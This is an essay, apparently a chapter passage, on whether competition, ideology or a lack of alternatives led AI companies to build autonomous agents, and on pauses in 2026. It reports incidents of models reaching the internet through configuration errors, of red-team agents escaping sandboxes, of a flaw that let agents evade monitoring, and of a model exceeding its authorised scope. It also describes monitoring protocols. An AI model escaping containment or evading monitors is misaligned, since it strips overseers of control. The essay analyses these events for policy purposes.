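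The old version of Anthropic's safety policy required the company to pause if its safeguards for a new model were not ready. Under the revised version, it should still pause if it is far ahead of its rivals, but it doesn't have to if it is level with OpenAI. The revision is unusually direct evidence that competition changed a company's safety commitments. It was also deliberate, since Anthropic had to consider going ahead without adequate safeguards and decide to allow itself to.

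In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and the Hugging Face incident could have been catastrophic with more capable agents. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. Under his plan, outside evaluators would first work inside each company with access like an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then coordinate on safety standards and the pace of progress, and governments would seek a global agreement.

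Amodei thinks calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Models could not yet act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree. He writes that studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. MONA's history partly supports him, because its developers could not build the realistic demonstrations they wanted. But he assumes researchers would have spent the time studying general models. They could also have worked on other designs, and the early experiments on process-based supervision did not need capable agents.

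In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei defends Anthropic's strategy of a "race to the top", in which it adopts responsible practices and rivals copy them. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of these practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. He admits that being ahead gives a company more influence over others but also accelerates the field.

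Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that this strategy means racing towards superintelligence to set a good example. He considers Anthropic's practices woefully inadequate, so he thinks the example does not justify racing. He also points out that Amodei accepts that a company can influence others from second place.

Amodei calls a full pause infeasible and undesirable. He says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that he believes developers can make it safe. Zvi wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined. If Amodei said yes, competition would explain most of his reluctance, but Zvi expects him to say no, which would mean he wants to continue even without rivals.

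### Google DeepMind's leader

In November 2022, a few weeks before ChatGPT's release, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he would advocate "not moving fast and breaking things" (Perrigo, 2025, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*). He compared some people in AI to experimenters who don't realise they are holding dangerous material. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) reports that in June he described "the most ferocious competitive environment" in history, worried about a race to the bottom among the top laboratories, and asked for regulation quick enough to keep up.

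In his comments about the race, Hassabis sounds pressured to move fast rather than happy to. But the leader of any competing company has reason to describe the competition as irresistible. Google DeepMind's spending on narrow systems after ChatGPT's release would be better evidence than his comments.

### Shrinking oversight as the stated plan

In *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*, the journalist Kelsey Piper (2026) argues that the companies have made their intentions public. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and Anthropic says it is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems. Piper expects this work to move faster than people can follow. Hundreds of thousands of agents would do the research, and the people overseeing them would rely on reports written by those same systems to know what they had done. Each report would arrive before anyone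 had finished reading the last.

Piper's argument assumes only that the companies succeed, and holds even if nothing malfunctions and no one breaks a promise. Arithmetic also supports it. She imagines AI doing two years of work in two weeks, a 52-fold speedup. That is far above the fivefold limit in the example of three-minute approvals, so a company that wants it must give up human approval of each step.

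Piper also cites OpenAI's report that the share of its research computing used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. That share must have started at 1 per cent or less, so the figure partly reflects a small starting point. The share still grew much faster than computing for customers did.

OpenAI answers, according to Fortune (2026), that people still judge which results to pursue and "decide whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems". On this account, people would keep the authority to interrupt and redirect the work but would know much less about it. In July, OpenAI's staff had the same authority over the agents attacking Hugging Face, but it was of little use until somebody noticed the attack.

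"Losing control" overstates what OpenAI says it wants. Pachocki, its chief scientist, calls keeping people involved the core challenge of automating AI research. But he also writes that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. OpenAI thus has a target date for the automated researcher but no solution to what he considers the main problem. Piper is right that the companies foresee a loss of oversight and are proceeding. Her argument is more relevant to how fast they automate research than to what kind of system they use, since Drexler's services could automate it too.

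### Ideology as the cause

Sam (2026) blames the companies' beliefs for their product choices in *Tracing the rogue ideology of the frontier labs to their product choices*, an essay published in October in the newsletter *Apperceptive*. Sam argues that many of the most important early technical staff at OpenAI and Anthropic held an almost religious conviction, drawn from an online community strongly influenced by Yudkowsky, that AI would surpass people and have alien motives of its own. When the approach this conviction first inspired did not succeed, the companies assumed that language models would soon fit the same expectation. Sam believes they are now making it come true, perhaps without meaning to, and treating each incident as confirmation.

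The Charter gives this some support, since OpenAI committed itself to high autonomy before customers were asking it for agents. Sam's account also explains why companies preparing to sell shares would publicly call their own products dangerous and propose slowing down.

But companies outside this culture have trained their models in similar ways. DeepSeek, in China, also chose to reward final results. It may have been following the American companies, but its stated reasons for no longer rewarding individual steps were technical. Agents also bring in revenue, which attracts companies whatever they believe. Ideology may explain why OpenAI started working towards autonomous systems early, but it is a less convincing explanation for why so many others followed.

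### The developers' defence

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, from 2023, says that discussing safety and capabilities separately is a "false dichotomy" and that the company's best safety work came from its most capable models. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* adds that alignment researchers will need AI systems to help them test ideas and find mistakes. Pachocki gives two examples of safety advances that depended on general progress: reinforcement learning from human feedback, which was essential to training early AI assistants, and chain-of-thought monitoring, which became possible with reasoning models.

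Developers mostly used human feedback on single responses, so the first example doesn't show that safety research needed long-running agents. Chain-of-thought monitoring did come from training on outcomes, but it mostly guards against dangers that came with the same training. OpenAI also finds that it becomes less reliable as models improve. We can't tell from either example how much control the same effort would have produced with another design.

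Pachocki sees defence against other AI as the strongest reason to train much smarter models quickly, because developers need powerful, aligned systems to secure infrastructure, stop rogue agents in real time and invent new protections. A non-agentic system could do some of this, for example by finding a flaw in a bank's software for an engineer to fix. Stopping an attack that moves faster than people can react requires a system that acts on its own, though it could have narrow permissions. The argument also encourages companies to race, because each company's stronger model gives the others a reason to build a stronger defence. Pachocki warns against using the need for defence as an excuse for recklessness.

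### What the companies gave up in 2026

The developers can also point to costs that they have accepted for the sake of safety.

| Company | Measure | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Held back its Mythos model | February to June |
| Anthropic | Paused higher-risk training environments | Several weeks, announced in August |
| OpenAI | Paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, announced in August |
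| OpenAI | Paused reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days, ending 1 October |
| OpenAI | Shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No new date reported in September |
| Anthropic | Delayed initial training of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January |
| Anthropic | Barred each new frontier model from research on making later models more capable | First 14 days after training |

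OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that in August, after the Hugging Face break-in, the company stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a restricted way of running code, then reviewed each use. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that smaller training runs and evaluations continued while the largest planned runs stayed on hold.

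OpenAI also extended its monitoring, which had not previously covered all training with tools. Classifiers now inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. A likely breach of a critical security boundary alerts three teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are supposed to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that this adds about 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the models it monitors. The company was evidently willing to accept a substantial alignment tax to keep the same kind of agent under better control, but only after an incident.

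OpenAI paused training in September after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI tested its repairs by having teams of agents try to escape. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the internet. OpenAI fixed these flaws and concluded that agents had no trivial way to get online without its monitors noticing, which leaves open the possibility of harder ways.

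The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI resumed training with internet access blocked. It also reports that METR and Redwood Research found a flaw earlier in the year that could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI says it has patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified the fixes.

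OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it could not constrain the model, the clearest case of a developer putting control ahead of a product. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

In its August statement, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic announced that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused riskier training environments. Its later delay did not follow an incident, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Amodei said the extra time let the company move staff to security work and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. Anthropic had also recently paused general releases of new frontier models.

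Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or can check when training begins. Anthropic released three models between the first essay on pacing and its stock market listing on 19 November, so the delay affected future products more than current sales. The writer still believes that Anthropic postponed something, because the company mentioned the delay in its prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk. Anthropic also warned in the prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". It therefore expects a conflict between safety and capability, which is part of what the fourth premise requires.

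The Mythos delay is the longest one whose length is known. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" because of it. Anthropic has therefore apparently accepted a delay about as long as the one that might result from a design that halved its agents' time horizon. But a company can keep using a model it has not released, whereas a weaker design would also slow the company's own research.

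The 14-day wait would slow progress much less. METR found that AI help had made Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast. Even if Anthropic gave up all of that help for two weeks, it would lose only about a week of progress at the faster rate. The rule withholds only the newest model, and only from capabilities research. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer almost too inadequate for words. He imagines six more generations of Claude after self-improvement takes off, and calculates that waiting 14 days for each would add 84 days.

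None of these measures replaced the general agent with another kind of system. The companies used the time to improve monitoring, isolation and alignment training.

### Speed, competition or no alternative

The companies may have built general agents because they preferred speed, faced competitive pressure or lacked a usable alternative. Each of these reasons would have led them to behave differently.

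| Explanation | What companies should do if it is right | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| They preferred speed | Skip even cheap safeguards and oppose limits on everyone | OpenAI left its monitors off the July tests | OpenAI and Anthropic held back models, and Anthropic asked for legal limits |
| Competition forced them | Show less restraint alone than they would accept together | Anthropic made its pause pledge depend on its lead | OpenAI and Anthropic both paused work without waiting for rivals |
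| They had no usable alternative | Test other designs seriously and drop them for technical reasons | DeepSeek abandoned step rewards after trying them | No frontier company has published a large trial of MONA or a similar design |

Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to improve later ones. A company that simply preferred speed would have little reason to ask for such a law. A cynic could answer that a uniform wait protects whoever is already ahead, and that talk of danger advertises a product's power. OpenAI skipped easy precautions, such as running its existing monitor on the July evaluations. These omissions are clearer evidence of a preference for speed, because a company focused on speed is more likely to overlook such steps.

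The same proposal gives a rough measure of competitive pressure. Anthropic will wait 14 days on its own, about a sixth to a quarter of the 60 to 90 days it wants everyone to wait. The race example predicts this pattern, because restraint benefits each developer more when the other is restrained too. Anthropic's decision to hold Mythos back also fits, because it was ahead at the time and could give up some of its lead.

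Responses to Amodei's proposal show how hard a joint slowdown would be. Altman agreed with him in September and promised to allow embedded evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected the proposal, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that China dismissed it as a "Cold War playbook". China's suspicion is understandable, since Amodei also wants tighter controls on advanced chip exports to China, as reported in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

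Competition can't explain everything, because the companies chose to compete. OpenAI decided in 2018 that it had to be at the cutting edge, and Amodei argues that Anthropic has more influence as a leader. Once a company makes leadership a condition of its mission, it will see any slower design as impossible because it would lose the lead, even if it could survive with a smaller share of the market.

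The lack of a usable alternative is a good explanation for the narrower decision not to train agents with MONA in 2025, but it explains less about earlier years. A company that wanted a more controllable agent but could not find one should have left signs of a serious search, such as large failed experiments. The nearest published example is DeepSeek's account of its attempt to use step rewards, but that work concerned mathematical reasoning, not control over agents.

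The explanations also apply differently to each company. At OpenAI, the ambition to build autonomous systems came first, and Pachocki now presents self-improvement as necessary for staying at the frontier. Anthropic's revised pledge and short waiting period point more strongly to competition, though Amodei's belief in the benefits of AI would give him a reason to continue even without competitors. Google DeepMind had more experience of useful narrow systems than the other two, so it can less easily claim that it had no alternative, at least in science. Hassabis blames competition, but his statements alone can't show how much competition influenced the company's decisions.

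Research budgets and internal comparisons of designs would be the best evidence. The fourth premise would be true of a company that estimated in 2024 that process-based agents would put it six months behind and cancelled the work for that reason, but false of one whose engineers concluded that the agents would be no easier to control. Embedded evaluators might eventually see such records, but Zvi reports that the companies have not given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect the companies' intellectual property.
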